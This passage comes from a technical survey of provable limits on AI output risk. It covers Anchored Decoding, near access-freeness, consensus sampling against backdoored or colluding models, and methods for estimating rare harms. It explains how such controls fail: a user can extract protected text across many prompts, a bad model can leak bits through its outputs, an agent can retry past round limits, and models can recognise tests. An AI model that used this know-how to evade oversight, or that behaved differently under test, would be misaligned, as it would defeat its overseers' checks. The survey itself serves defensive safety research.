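| thirteen | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.270 | 0.553 | 0.033 | 0.090 |

The strong model is 3.5 nats from the safe one at this word. A KL budget of half a nat sets θ at 0.42 and makes Orwell's word 13 times as likely as under the safe model, and 1.5 nats make it 28 times as likely. Under max-divergence, the solution is

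π(w) = min(c·s(w), exp(k_t)·p(w)),

with c chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. This follows the strong model's proportions except where a word reaches the cap. With half a nat, "thirteen" can be at most 1.65 times as likely as under the safe model.

### From token budgets to a limit on the whole output

The chain rule turns these token limits into a limit on the whole output. An output's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios, so averaging over outputs gives

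KL(π‖p) for the output = average under π of the sum of the token divergences.

If the token divergences add up to at most K along every possible output, the divergence over whole outputs is also at most K. The same holds for max-divergence, because the sum of the log-ratios can't exceed the sum of the token limits.

An equal budget for every token would waste most of it, because the two models agree closely on many tokens. He and colleagues therefore carry unspent budget forward. With an allowance of k nats per token, counting tokens from 1,

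k_t = max(0, t·k − divergence used so far − deduction for the prompt).

If k is 1.5 and the first ten tokens use 0.2 nats each, the eleventh can use up to 14.5.

The deduction makes the method stricter when a prompt looks familiar to the strong model. The program calculates ln(s/p) for each token of the prompt and averages the five largest positive values. If the average is 12 nats, the first eight output tokens come straight from the safe model. The deduction was added after He and colleagues found that copying usually begins early in a continuation. Both adjustments improved the balance between copying and usefulness in their tests.

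### Results with six pairs of models

He et al. paired each of three strong models with each of two safe ones, TinyComma 1.8B and Comma 7B. Only one of the six pairs shares a tokenizer, so they worked byte by byte for the other five. They prompted the models with excerpts from 16 copyrighted novels and scored how much of the copying gap between the strong and safe models each method closed, using six measures of overlap.

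They also measured two kinds of usefulness. Fluency is a score from 1 to 5 that GPT-4.1 mini gave the continuations of the novels. Factuality is the share of claims in generated biographies that web searches supported. The table shows the best results among settings that closed at least 75% of the copying gap. (He and colleagues' abstract describes the method as closing "up to" 75%.)

| Strong model | Safe model | Factuality: safe alone | Factuality: anchored | Fluency: safe alone | Fluency: anchored |
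|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | TinyComma 1.8B | 0.09 | 0.53 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Comma 7B | 0.16 | 0.52 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | TinyComma 1.8B | 0.09 | 0.48 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Comma 7B | 0.16 | 0.49 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | TinyComma 1.8B | 0.09 | 0.56 | 3.0 | 4.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Comma 7B | 0.16 | 0.56 | 4.1 | 4.5 |

For the first pair, the best competing method scored 0.44 for factuality and 3.8 for fluency. CP-Fuse scored only 0.20 and 3.2, but He and colleagues note that it was not designed to combine a safe model with a risky one. The max-divergence variant gave more fluent text than the KL version for the same reduction in copying, but less accurate biographies.

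The first pair took only about 1.1 times as long to generate text as the strong model alone, because the safe model is much smaller. Byte-by-byte generation took 1.5 times as long, and calculating the deduction for the prompt delayed the first byte by more than three seconds.

### What a budget of 300 nats guarantees

He and colleagues limit outputs to 200 tokens and treat k = 1.5 as a representative setting for strong protection, so the total budget is 200 × 1.5 = 300 nats. With this budget, the KL event bound allows the policy to reproduce the 200-token passage up to 47% of the time, even though the safe model reproduces it with probability e⁻⁶⁴⁰.

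The method is much safer than that figure suggests, because it limits the divergence along every possible output, not just on average. A policy with a 47% chance, fixed at the start, of reciting the passage would use 640 nats whenever it did so, which the token budgets don't allow. If all 200 tokens are equally hard for the safe model to guess, the policy can give each one a probability of at most 66%, so the probability of reciting the whole passage is at most about 10⁻³⁶. The table compares the bounds at several settings, ignoring any deduction for the prompt.

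| k per token | Total K | KL bound for the whole output | KL limit along every output | Max-divergence limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 3.1% | 10⁻¹⁶² | 10⁻²⁶⁹ |
| 1.5 | 300 | 47% | 10⁻³⁶ | 10⁻¹⁴⁸ |
| 3 | 600 | 94% | 0.6% | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 5 | 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The fourth column depends on how evenly the 640 nats are spread across the tokens. If all 640 came from the last token, the bound would return to 47%. Near copies also count as infringement, and the safe model is more likely to produce a near copy than the exact text.

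Carrying unused budget forward weakens the protection for later passages. Suppose the first 150 tokens use none of the budget and the last 50 could reproduce part of a novel. The safe model would reproduce those 50 tokens with probability e⁻¹⁶⁰, but 300 nats are available by then, so neither divergence gives a bound. With a fixed KL limit of 1.5 nats per token, the bound would be about one in a billion. He et al. tested fixed limits and found a worse balance between copying and usefulness.

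Anchored Decoding can work in practice at settings where there is no theoretical guarantee. In one example from He and colleagues, the strong model continued the opening of Donna Tartt's *The Goldfinch* word for word. With Anchored Decoding, the continuation differed from the novel at every setting shown up to k = 10, but the novel's text reappeared at k = 15.

The budget is far too large to guard against most other harms. At k = 1.5, ten tokens give a budget of 15 nats, which is enough to make a one-in-a-million harm certain. If the safe model has a 1% chance of writing a script that deletes a user's backups, the budget for four tokens is enough to let the policy write one every time. He et al. suggest using the method for code safety, privacy and other purposes, but a budget that works against copying whole pages would give no guarantee against a short harmful output. The developer would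 need a much smaller budget, probably with the max-divergence variant.

He and colleagues sample at a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely tokens even more likely. They apply the limit after this adjustment, so the guarantee is relative to the adjusted safe model.

### Verbatim copying from a near access-free model

A model can satisfy near access-freeness and still let users copy its training data word for word. Aloni Cohen (2026), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proves this in two ways. (This is a different Cohen from the one whose team studied pessimistic imitators.)

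The first proof concerns CP-Δ. Suppose the training method builds a lookup table that maps each work's ideas, which copyright doesn't protect, to its full text. A user describes a rhyming book of advice about setting out in life, and the model trained on Dr. Seuss's *Oh, the Places You'll Go!* returns the whole book with probability 1. The other model has never seen the book and gives that text a tiny but positive probability. CP-Δ takes the minimum of the two distributions, which is zero for every output except the book, and rescales it, so the combined model returns the book every time.

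This is consistent with Vyas and colleagues' theorem, in which the limit on the divergence grows with how much the two models disagree on each prompt. Here they disagree almost completely, so the limit is very large. In the earlier example, the memorised texts disappeared because the models shared half their probability.

The second proof shows that a user can recover a protected text even when a small limit holds for every prompt. In it, the safe model answers every prompt with a random bit. A policy that returns a chosen bit of the protected text makes that answer only twice as likely, which is a max-divergence of one bit. A user can recover a 1,000-character text stored in 8,000 bits with 8,000 prompts. Under a limit of 0.1 bits, each answer can be right 54% of the time, so the user can ask for each bit thousands of times and take the majority answer. Every answer stays within the limit,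 but the limits add up across prompts, as token budgets do.

Cohen built both models to fail, and concedes that near access-freeness may still offer useful protection in many natural settings. The VA3 attack, by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi, provides some evidence about ordinary image generators. Given a copyrighted image's original caption, a protected model produced an infringing image in 0.40% of attempts. Drawing repeatedly and keeping the closest match raised this to 13.64%, and optimised prompts raised it to 77.36%. Cohen considers this strong evidence of weakness in CP-k, but notes that the experiment accepted a fixed share of outputs instead of using a fixed k, so the original theorem does not directly apply.

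Anchored Decoding avoids the first problem because its budget doesn't grow when the two models disagree. It still has the second, because every prompt starts with a new budget. A user could request a novel in pieces of 200 tokens, supplying the previous page with each request. Sharing one budget across a conversation would prevent this, but only until the user started another conversation.

Cohen instead proposes limiting how much each work can affect the trained model itself. The definition uses a hypothetical "clean room", where the same user has a model trained without a particular work. A user is blameless to degree β if their chance of copying in the clean room is at most β. The training method is acceptable if every such user's chance of copying with the real model is at most κ, however many prompts they send.

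Differentially private training meets this standard if no copyrighted work's protected expression appears in more than one training example. Under such training, adding or removing one example makes no resulting model more than e^ε times as likely, apart from a small failure probability. This ratio cap applies to the model itself, so it also covers anything a user does with it. If the data contain material from N copyrighted works and the failure probability is zero, the chance of copying is at most (e^ε·N + 1)·β.

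With ε = 5 and 200,000 works, keeping that chance below 10% requires a β of about three in a billion. Cohen's example puts it at about one in a million, which is too high by this formula. Cohen conjectures that a conscientious user could achieve a β between one in a million and one in a billion, but nobody, including the user, can check this. Preparing suitable data also requires finding every quotation, parody and adaptation of the same work. Cohen thinks this is feasible for tens of thousands of examples, enough to fine-tune a model, but hopeless for the data needed to train a large one from scratch.

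## Consensus sampling: when it is unknown which model is safe

Anchored Decoding works only if the developer knows which of the two models is safe. Consensus sampling, which Kalai and colleagues published in November 2025, drops that requirement. The developer has k models and assumes that at least s of them rarely do harm, but doesn't know which. The others may be faulty or under an attacker's control. The method combines all k models into one policy, which sometimes returns no answer. The policy's risk is at most a chosen multiple of the safe models' average risk.

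Suppose two models separately answer the same question with the same long text. Even if one of them is malicious, the text is one that the other would also write. Long texts almost never match exactly, but an algorithm can compute how likely each model was to write a given text. If model A drafts a computer program and model B gives that draft nearly the same probability, returning it is about as safe as returning one of B's own drafts. A draft with a planted flaw would usually fail that comparison. The method also loses brilliant answers that only one model could have found, which Kalai and colleagues accept because that model could be the malicious one.

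### One round with three models

For each prompt, the program works as follows:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an output from it. This is the same as drawing from the average of the models.
2. Compute the output's probability under every model.
3. Accept the output with probability equal to the mean of the s smallest of these probabilities divided by the mean of all k.
4. After a rejection, start again. After R rejections, abstain.

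In the next example, three models write a script to free disk space, and the developer assumes two of them are safe. Model C is the unsafe one.

| Output | Model A | Model B | Model C | Mean of two smallest | Mean of all three | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists large files and asks before deleting | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.250 | 0.367 | 68% |
| Deletes temporary files | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.245 | 0.360 | 68% |
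| Deletes the user's backups | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.010 | 0.273 | 3.7% |

If the program picked a model at random and returned its output, it would return the backup-deleting script 27% of the time. In one round of consensus sampling, the program also drafts that script 27% of the time, but it accepts only 3.7% of those drafts, so it returns the script in 1% of rounds. It returns a harmless script in 49.5% of rounds and rejects its draft in the remaining 49.5%.

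### Why the risk stays bounded

The chance of drafting an output y is its mean probability over all k models. Multiplying by the chance of acceptance cancels that mean, so a single round returns y with probability

g(y) = mean of the s smallest probabilities that the models give to y.

Now take the s models that are least likely to do harm. Their average probability for y is at least g(y), because g(y) uses the s smallest values. Adding up over the unsafe set E, a single round returns something harmful with probability no higher than the average risk of those s models. The program runs at most R rounds, so

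π(E) ≤ R × average of p_i(E) over the s safest models.

This holds for every prompt and every set E, even if the models have nothing in common. The same argument applies to single outputs, so the policy has a ratio cap of R relative to the average of the safe models. That average is the trusted distribution, although nobody knows which models it includes.

If users can trick even the safe models into causing harm 5% of the time, a bound of 10 times the safe models' risk allows harm up to half the time. Kalai and colleagues therefore aim the method at harmful outputs that a well-behaved model would almost never produce, such as a program with a hidden security flaw. They also expect it to work better against backdoors than against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), because an attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than k − s models, while some jailbreaks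 work on many models from different developers.

### How often the program abstains

Let Z be the sum of g(y) over all outputs, which is the chance that a round returns an output. The program abstains with probability (1 − Z)^R. In the example, Z is 0.505, so the program abstains 49.5% of the time with one round, 12% with three and 0.09% with ten.

A bad model can lower Z by giving good answers very little probability, but a safe majority limits how far Z can fall. The overlap Δ of the safe models is the sum, over all outputs, of the lowest probability that any safe model gives the output. It is 1 if the safe models are identical and 0 if no output is possible under all of them. If two of three models are safe, only the bad model can give an output less probability than both safe models do, so the second-smallest probability is at least the lower of the two safe ones. The mean of the two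 smallest is then at least half that lower safe probability. Summing over outputs gives Z ≥ Δ/2, and for any safe majority Z ≥ Δ/s.

If two safe models out of three have an overlap of 0.2, then Z is at least 0.1 and the program abstains with probability at most 0.9^R after R rounds. This bound is 35% for 10 rounds and 1% for 44. Without a safe majority, the limit on risk still holds, but the unsafe models can make the program abstain every time.

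Extra rounds increase the risk by less than the factor R suggests. Whenever the program answers, its output follows the distribution g(y)/Z regardless of R, so its risk never exceeds 1/Z times the safe models' average risk. If Z is 0.1, a program that runs up to 44 rounds has at most 9.9 times that average risk.

### Why no other rule offers a better trade

Kalai and colleagues prove that no rule can abstain less often than consensus sampling without a weaker worst-case guarantee. If a rule always answers and its distribution differs from g(y)/Z, it must give some output y a probability above g(y)/Z, because both distributions sum to one. The s models that give y the least probability could be the safe ones, and their average probability for y is g(y). The rule would then make y more than 1/Z times as likely as the safe models do on average, so 1/Z is the best factor that a rule can guarantee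 if it always answers. A rule that answers only part of the time can lower the factor in the same proportion, as consensus sampling does.

With s = 1 and no limit on rounds, consensus sampling reduces to the max-divergence version of CP-Δ, the copyright algorithm by Vyas and colleagues that inspired consensus sampling. CP-Δ never abstains, so its factor 1/Z can be very large. In Aloni Cohen's lookup-table example, where CP-Δ returned a whole book, consensus sampling with a moderate round limit R would almost certainly have abstained.

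### How much a bad model can convey

A malicious model might try to pass information to someone through the outputs. Kalai and colleagues prove that consensus sampling has exactly the same output distribution as some procedure that draws R outputs from the average of the safe models' distributions and lets the bad models choose which one to return, or none. The bad models have only R + 1 options, so they can add at most log₂(R + 1) bits to what the safe models' outputs already convey.

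With R = 4, the limit is 2.3 bits per answer, while a 16-digit card number takes about 53 bits to encode. The bad models play the same role as a malicious selector in best-of-n sampling.

### A sanity check with images

Kalai and colleagues tried the method on 30 image prompts with three sources, one of which put a hidden message in every image. Picking a source at random would return an unsafe image a third of the time. Consensus sampling with s = 2 returned no unsafe images. Its abstention rate fell from 37% at R = 1 to 23%, 10% and finally zero at R = 4.

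The paper calls the test a sanity check, and the conditions were easy. The two safe sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely, and the unsafe source shared almost nothing with them. Z is then one half, and the formula predicts that the program abstains 6% of the time at R = 4, or about twice in 30 prompts. The test had no abstentions and no unsafe images in 30 prompts, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 12% for each.

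### Long answers rarely overlap

Independently trained language models may have almost no overlap on long texts. For a single token, the overlap of two models is 1 minus their total variation distance. *Not-a-Bandit* (2025) explains that this overlap is also the acceptance rate in speculative decoding, which speeds up a large model by having a small one draft its tokens. *Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding* (2026) reports an average acceptance rate of 0.54 when a 1-billion-parameter model drafts for a 7-billion-parameter one. According to *DIVERSED* (2026), the chance that a whole run of drafted tokens is accepted falls exponentially with the run's length.

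If two models' overlap were exactly 0.54 at every token, their overlap on a 100-token answer would be at least 0.54¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²⁷, and at most seven in a million. The upper limit holds because the overlap can't exceed the sum of √(p₁(y)·p₂(y)) over all answers y, and each token multiplies that sum by at most √(1 − 0.46²), or 0.888. Even at the upper limit, with a third model that has no overlap with the other two, the program would need about 670,000 rounds to answer 90% of the time.

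Actual overlap may be higher, because models adapt to the preceding text. A model that rarely uses a certain punctuation style will often continue it once it appears in the text, so a difference in habits doesn't necessarily reduce the overlap again at every sentence. Models also overlap much more on short, tightly specified answers, such as a yes or no, a chemical formula or a name, than on essays.

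In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) tested the method on models they had fine-tuned themselves. In one setting, two models had each learned to begin their answers with a different word. Consensus sampling abstained on all 64 requests, because neither model would have written the other's opening word. In another setting, some models had learned from bad medical advice and others from good advice. The program could make up to 20 draws per request.

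| Models trained on bad advice | Models trained on good advice | s | Medical answers returned | Bad answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 89 of 320 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 of 80 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 of 80 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 of 80 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 78 of 80 | 1 |

The last two rows use the same four models. With s = 1, an answer needs support from every model, including the bad one. With s = 3, it can pass even if the bad model gives it almost no probability. But the three good models were trained on the same data and differed only in random seed, so they overlapped far more than models from separate developers would.

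Narang and colleagues prefer to check agreement at every token, so that a disagreement rules out one continuation instead of the whole answer. One of their rules makes each next token's probability proportional to the lowest probability any model gives it. Another starts from the original model and keeps only the changes that all the fine-tuned models share. Both rules produced an answer to every request. With the five bad models and one good one, the first rule gave 22 bad medical answers out of 320 and the second gave 5, compared with 28 for a single model trained on all the data. But neither rule puts a fixed cap on the ratio for the whole answer, because rescaling the probabilities at every token can raise the ratio each time.

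A developer could also try to build models that overlap more. Kalai and colleagues suggest relying on a small model that is too weak to plant subtle harms. Several large models would each write a short hint and the small model would write the answer, so the distributions being compared would all come from that one model. They haven't tested this. They also describe a variant that multiplies every acceptance probability by up to 2^L. It abstains much less often, but the guaranteed factor rises from R to 2^L·R.

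### Faults that the safe models share

If all k models share a fault, agreement between them is not evidence of safety. The bound still holds, but the average risk on its right-hand side is high. This average is also high if the developer sets s too large. For example, with s = 2 and risks of 1%, 80% and 80%, the average over the two safest models is 40.5%.

Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the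 time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

These errors are ordinary misconceptions on multiple-choice tests, and they probably come from similar training data. A flaw that an attacker plants in one company's model need not appear in another's. The evidence is therefore strongest against using consensus to catch unintentional errors, such as an insecure coding habit that every model learned from the same websites.

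Choosing models that differ more may help a little. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models by how well a compression program could exploit similarities between their texts. The least similar pairs still agreed on wrong answers more often than chance would predict, but the excess was about half that of the most similar pairs.

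The need for models that fail independently conflicts with the need for overlap. Models from separate developers are more likely to fail independently but less likely to write the same text. Models that differ only in their random seeds overlap well but share any flaws in their data. Consensus sampling needs models that agree closely on good answers and disagree on harmful ones, and nobody has yet shown how to train such a set for long answers.

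### Repeated requests

As with best-of-n, the guarantee covers one request, and the risk adds up over many requests. The limit on information adds up too, so 1,000 answers at R = 4 could carry about 2,300 bits.

Resubmitting a prompt after an abstention has the same effect as raising R. An agent that retries until it gets an answer removes the limit on rounds, leaving only the factor 1/Z. A developer who relies on R has to count rounds across all attempts at the same prompt.

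### Reliable Consensus Sampling

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (December 2025) proposes Reliable Consensus Sampling, a version that never abstains. It runs the same R rounds but records the rejected drafts. If every round fails, it takes up to s drafts with the highest acceptance probabilities. It then returns the one with the largest total probability, counting only the k − s models that give that draft the highest probabilities. This last step is meant to stop bad models from blocking a good answer by giving it a very low probability.

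The fallback adds a term to the bound:

π(E) ≤ R × (average risk of the safe models) + (1 − Z)^R · ρ(E),

where ρ(E) is the chance that the fallback returns something harmful. The paper treats the added term as negligible because (1 − Z)^R shrinks exponentially with R. That is true only if Z is not itself tiny, and it often is for long texts.

With R = 1, the new method returns its only draft whether or not it accepts it, so it is the same as picking a model at random. In the disk-space example, it deletes the backups 27% of the time. With R = 3, the fallback runs 12% of the time and chooses the harmful script in 55% of those cases, because model C's 0.80 is the highest probability in the table. The overall risk is then 8.4%, compared with 1.7% for ordinary consensus sampling, whose bound is 3%. By the optimality theorem, no rule that always answers can guarantee a factor below 1/Z, and this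 method does not achieve 1/Z.

The paper's experiments show a similar trade-off. They simulate the unsafe models by perturbing the safe models' probabilities, and they count an answer as safe if it came from a safe model, regardless of its content.

| Result | Consensus sampling, safe majority | Reliable version, safe majority | Consensus sampling, unsafe models collude | Reliable version, unsafe models collude |
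|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer from a safe model | 20.4% | 82.9% | 1.5% | 67.9% |
| Answer from an unsafe model | 7.8% | 17.1% | 15.6% | 32.1% |
| No answer | 71.8% | 0% | 83.0% | 0% |

The paper reports a large gain in safety because its "safe rate" counts every abstention as a failure. The share of requests answered by an unsafe model roughly doubles, but when most of the models are safe, the share of answers that come from safe models rises from 72% to 83%. The new method is therefore better in these simulations if a missing answer is as bad as a harmful one.

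An extension of consensus sampling learns from feedback. When someone later finds an answer unsafe, it stops drawing similar answers from the model that gave that answer the highest probability. In simulations, about 90% of the models it singled out were unsafe. But the method depends on somebody recognising the harm, which may never happen with the hidden flaws that consensus sampling was designed for.

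A developer who has a weaker model with a known low risk could return that model's answer instead of abstaining. The added term would then be at most the weaker model's risk, but users would get an answer from a less capable model whenever the stronger models disagreed.

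## Measuring the reference model's risk and setting the limit

Every bound so far, including the one for consensus sampling, contains the reference model's own chance of harm, p(E). Without an estimate of p(E), a developer has only a relative guarantee. For example, a ratio cap of 100 allows up to 100 times an unknown risk. *Embedded Agency* raises this objection to quantilizers, arguing that it is unclear both where the trusted distribution comes from and how to estimate the expected error under it.

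### Where a trusted distribution comes from

Human demonstrations are one candidate for the trusted distribution, but people make mistakes, and a record of good behaviour covers only the situations in which it was recorded. Demonstrations also tend to be few. Carey's quantilizer for Video Pinball had 380 to learn from, and even if none of them had contained a harm, people might still have done harm in 0.8% of games. The developer ultimately deploys a learned imitator, which may be less safe than the people it copies.

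An earlier deployed model has a record of real use, often over millions of conversations, which may have revealed harms that no test would have caught. But that record reflects the users the model had at the time. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour across four releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series. Rates typically varied more within one model's deployment than from one model to the next, although changes to the system prompt may explain part of this. An estimate of p(E) can therefore go out of date even if the model doesn't change.

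Test results are a poor substitute for a record of real use, because models can often tell when they are being tested. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own past runs, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from standard evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. If a reference model behaves better when it recognises a test, the tests will underestimate its risk.

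A model trained on vetted data should be trusted to avoid only the harms that the vetting covered. For example, He and colleagues' smaller safe model was very unlikely to recite a copyrighted novel, but web searches didn't support most of the claims in the biographies it wrote. Vetting also misses any problem the checkers can't detect. Consensus sampling doesn't require knowing which model is safe, but it still requires knowing how safe that model is.

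### How many clean trials a cap needs

Suppose a developer runs the reference on m independent prompts and sees no harm. The chance of this is (1 − p(E))^m, or roughly exp(−m·p(E)), which falls to 5% when m·p(E) reaches ln 20, or about 3. So with 95% confidence,

p(E) ≤ 3/m.

One harm among the m trials raises the limit to about 4.7/m, and two raise it to 6.3/m.

To keep π(E) below 1% with a ratio cap of 100, the developer has to show that p(E) is at most one in 10,000. That takes about 30,000 trials in which E never occurs. The next table gives the number of trials for other caps and targets.

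| Ratio cap B | Harm below 1% | Harm below 1 in 10,000 | Harm below 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,500 | 150,000 | 15 million |
| 16 | 4,800 | 480,000 | 48 million |
| 100 | 30,000 | 3 million | 300 million |

A reference model that only just meets the requirement will nearly always fail the test. If its true risk is one in 10,000, it has only a 5% chance of passing all 30,000 trials. At one in 100,000 the chance is 74%, so the reference needs to be around ten times safer than the requirement to have a good chance of passing.

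The number of clean trials needed depends heavily on the choice of divergence. With a limit of one nat on max-divergence, about 800 clean trials support a 1% target. The same limit on Rényi divergence of order 2 requires about 52,000, and with the same limit on KL divergence, no feasible number is enough.

The trial prompts have to follow the same distribution as the prompts in deployment, because failures can be concentrated in a small share of prompts. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) varied the names and numbers in school mathematics problems. On one problem, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, involved the fraction 2/7. A test set without that fraction would have made the model look more than five times as reliable. The wording of a prompt can also change the failure rate. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model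 Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had another model paraphrase harmful requests, without trying to trick the target model. For one request, the most harmful of 25 paraphrases raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 from one in a million to 19%. A ratio cap of 5 gives almost no protection on that paraphrase, because it allows a chance of up to 95%.

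Independent trials are hard to obtain with agents. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that independence is usually justified by assuming that the system's memory and surroundings reset between tasks. An agent that carries memory or files from one task to the next violates this assumption, so 30,000 of its steps may amount to far fewer independent trials.

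Finally, measuring the reference model's risk requires a judge that can recognise harmful outputs. The event bounds cover harms that nobody can detect, but trials can't measure how often those harms occur. If the judge catches half of all harmful outputs, the upper limit doubles to 6/m. If it catches none, 30,000 clean trials provide no evidence about the risk. The method's main attraction, that the unsafe set can stay unknown, therefore applies only to multiplying the reference model's risk by B, not to measuring that risk.

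### Estimating harms too rare to sample

Several recent methods reduce the number of trials by sampling where harm is more likely. Angell and colleagues make an unsafe version, q, of the original model, p, by adding a vector to its internal activations that weakens its tendency to refuse. They sample from q and weight each harmful output y by p(y)/q(y) to correct for q producing harmful outputs more often than p. On 313 harmful requests and five open-weight models, the estimates generally agreed with those from plain sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000, the level that the example with B = 100 requires.

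The estimate is correct on average, but if the added vector doesn't make some kind of harm more likely, that harm will seldom appear in the sample and most estimates will be too low. The comparison with plain sampling used 10,000 outputs per request, which is too few to confirm the method's lowest estimates, some of which are below one in a billion. The method also needs the model's weights and a reliable judge.

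Kim and colleagues start from uniform sampling and repeatedly shift towards the inputs that produced failures. In the best case, this reduced the number of model runs needed for the same precision 156-fold, though for another model and problem the reduction was between 4-fold and 16-fold. They tested the method on mathematics problems, whose answers a program can check, and left out combinations of model and problem with too few failures to study. The search also stays at uniform sampling until it finds a first failure, so it would not reduce the number of runs for a reference model that has never been seen to do harm.

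When harm comes in degrees, a program can estimate the probability of severe harm in stages. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, express a small probability as a product of larger ones. For example, if one prompt in ten gets a fairly long answer, one in ten of those gets a very long answer, and so on for four stages, the probability of reaching the last stage is one in 10,000. The program generates new prompts near the ones that reached each stage. It needed as few as 200 evaluations and no access to the model's internals. But it measured wasteful behaviour, such as endless repetition, on artificial prompts of random tokens, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the results as rates in deployment. The method also relies on intermediate stages, which don't exist for a hidden trigger that does nothing until the exact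 phrase appears.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead extrapolate from the riskiest test queries. They compute each test query's probability P of producing a harmful answer, convert it to a score of −ln(−ln P), and take the ten highest scores. Extreme value theory suggests that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises. They extend this line to predict how dangerous the worst query will be in a much larger deployment.

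When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all settings, the average error was a factor of about 50, and 34% of the forecasts were too low. If a developer tightened the cap to allow for a 50-fold error, it would have to fall from 100 to 2. Jones and colleagues also assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, which may not hold when attackers adapt.

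Williams and colleagues estimate how often a new model will misbehave by taking users' conversations with the previous model, removing the last reply and having the new model write it instead. Most predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The largest error was a factor of 21, for using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. For GPT-5.4, the forecast was no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's, though it was better for most of the rates that changed substantially.

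Their threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour was about 0.003%, the value the 3/m rule gives for 100,000 conversations. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

For harms that people have already observed and a judge can recognise, these methods could reduce the number of trials from 30,000 to a few thousand, and sometimes to a few hundred. They mostly produce estimates rather than upper limits, so a developer still needs a margin for error. A harm that nobody has observed yet would still require close to 30,000 trials.

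### Conformal Policy Control

Multiplying p(E) by the cap assumes that the new policy makes every harmful output as much likelier as the cap allows. *Conformal Policy Control* checks this against records of what the safe policy actually did. It belongs to a family of statistical methods, called conformal, that give guarantees from a limited number of observations without assuming a particular model of the data. The user states a tolerance α for the average loss, and the procedure finds how far the policy may move:

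1. Run the safe policy p and record each output and its loss, a number between 0 and some known maximum. Keep some of the records for calibration. The others can help train an optimised policy s.
2. For a threshold B, define the capped policy π(y) = min(s(y), B·p(y))/Z, where Z makes the probabilities sum to one.
3. Weight each calibration record by π(y)/p(y). Add one imaginary record with the largest possible weight and the largest possible loss, to stand for the next output, whose loss is still unknown. The weighted average loss is the adjusted risk.
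4. Begin with a threshold so low that π equals the safe policy, and raise it in steps. Stop when the adjusted risk first exceeds α, and keep the last threshold that passed.
5. To use the chosen policy, draw an output from s and accept it with probability min(1, B·p(y)/s(y)). After a rejection, draw again.

In the disk-space example, let s be the strong policy, which deletes the backups 58% of the time. Suppose the developer has 1,000 records from the reference, and ten show deleted backups, each with a loss of 1. For simplicity, assume the other outputs also appear exactly as often as the reference's probabilities predict.

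| Threshold B | Largest ratio π/p | Average score | Deletes the backups | Adjusted risk | Deletes temporary files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 (the reference) | 1.0 | 1.31 | 1.0% | 1.1% | 39% |
| 0.1 | 2.0 | 1.82 | 2.0% | 2.2% | 78% |
| 1 | 2.4 | 2.00 | 2.4% | 2.7% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 2.02 | 4.5% | 4.9% | 93% |
| 3 | 6.6 | 2.04 | 6.6% | 7.2% | 91% |
| No limit | 57.8 | 2.57 | 58% | 60% | 41% |

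With a tolerance of 5%, the search stops at B = 3 and returns B = 2. The resulting policy keeps most of the strong policy's gain in score and deletes the backups 4.5% of the time. The sampler accepts about 44% of the strong policy's drafts. Dividing by Z raises every ratio, so the ratio cap is B/Z rather than the threshold B, and a developer who also wants a fixed cap has to check B/Z.

The last column shows why the search has to start with the most cautious threshold. If deleting temporary files were the harm, the risk would rise from 39% under the reference to 95% at B = 1, then fall to 41% with no limit. A low threshold removes the strong policy's preference for deleting backups, and most of that probability goes to the temporary files. Earlier conformal methods assumed that risk only rises or only falls as the setting increases. Without that assumption, a developer who tries many thresholds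 and keeps the least cautious one that looks safe will tend to pick one whose risk the data happen to understate. To guard against this, the developer accepts a threshold only if it and every more cautious threshold on the list pass.

### What the guarantee requires

Prinster and colleagues prove that, when losses have a maximum of M,

average loss ≤ α + max(α, M − α)·ε.

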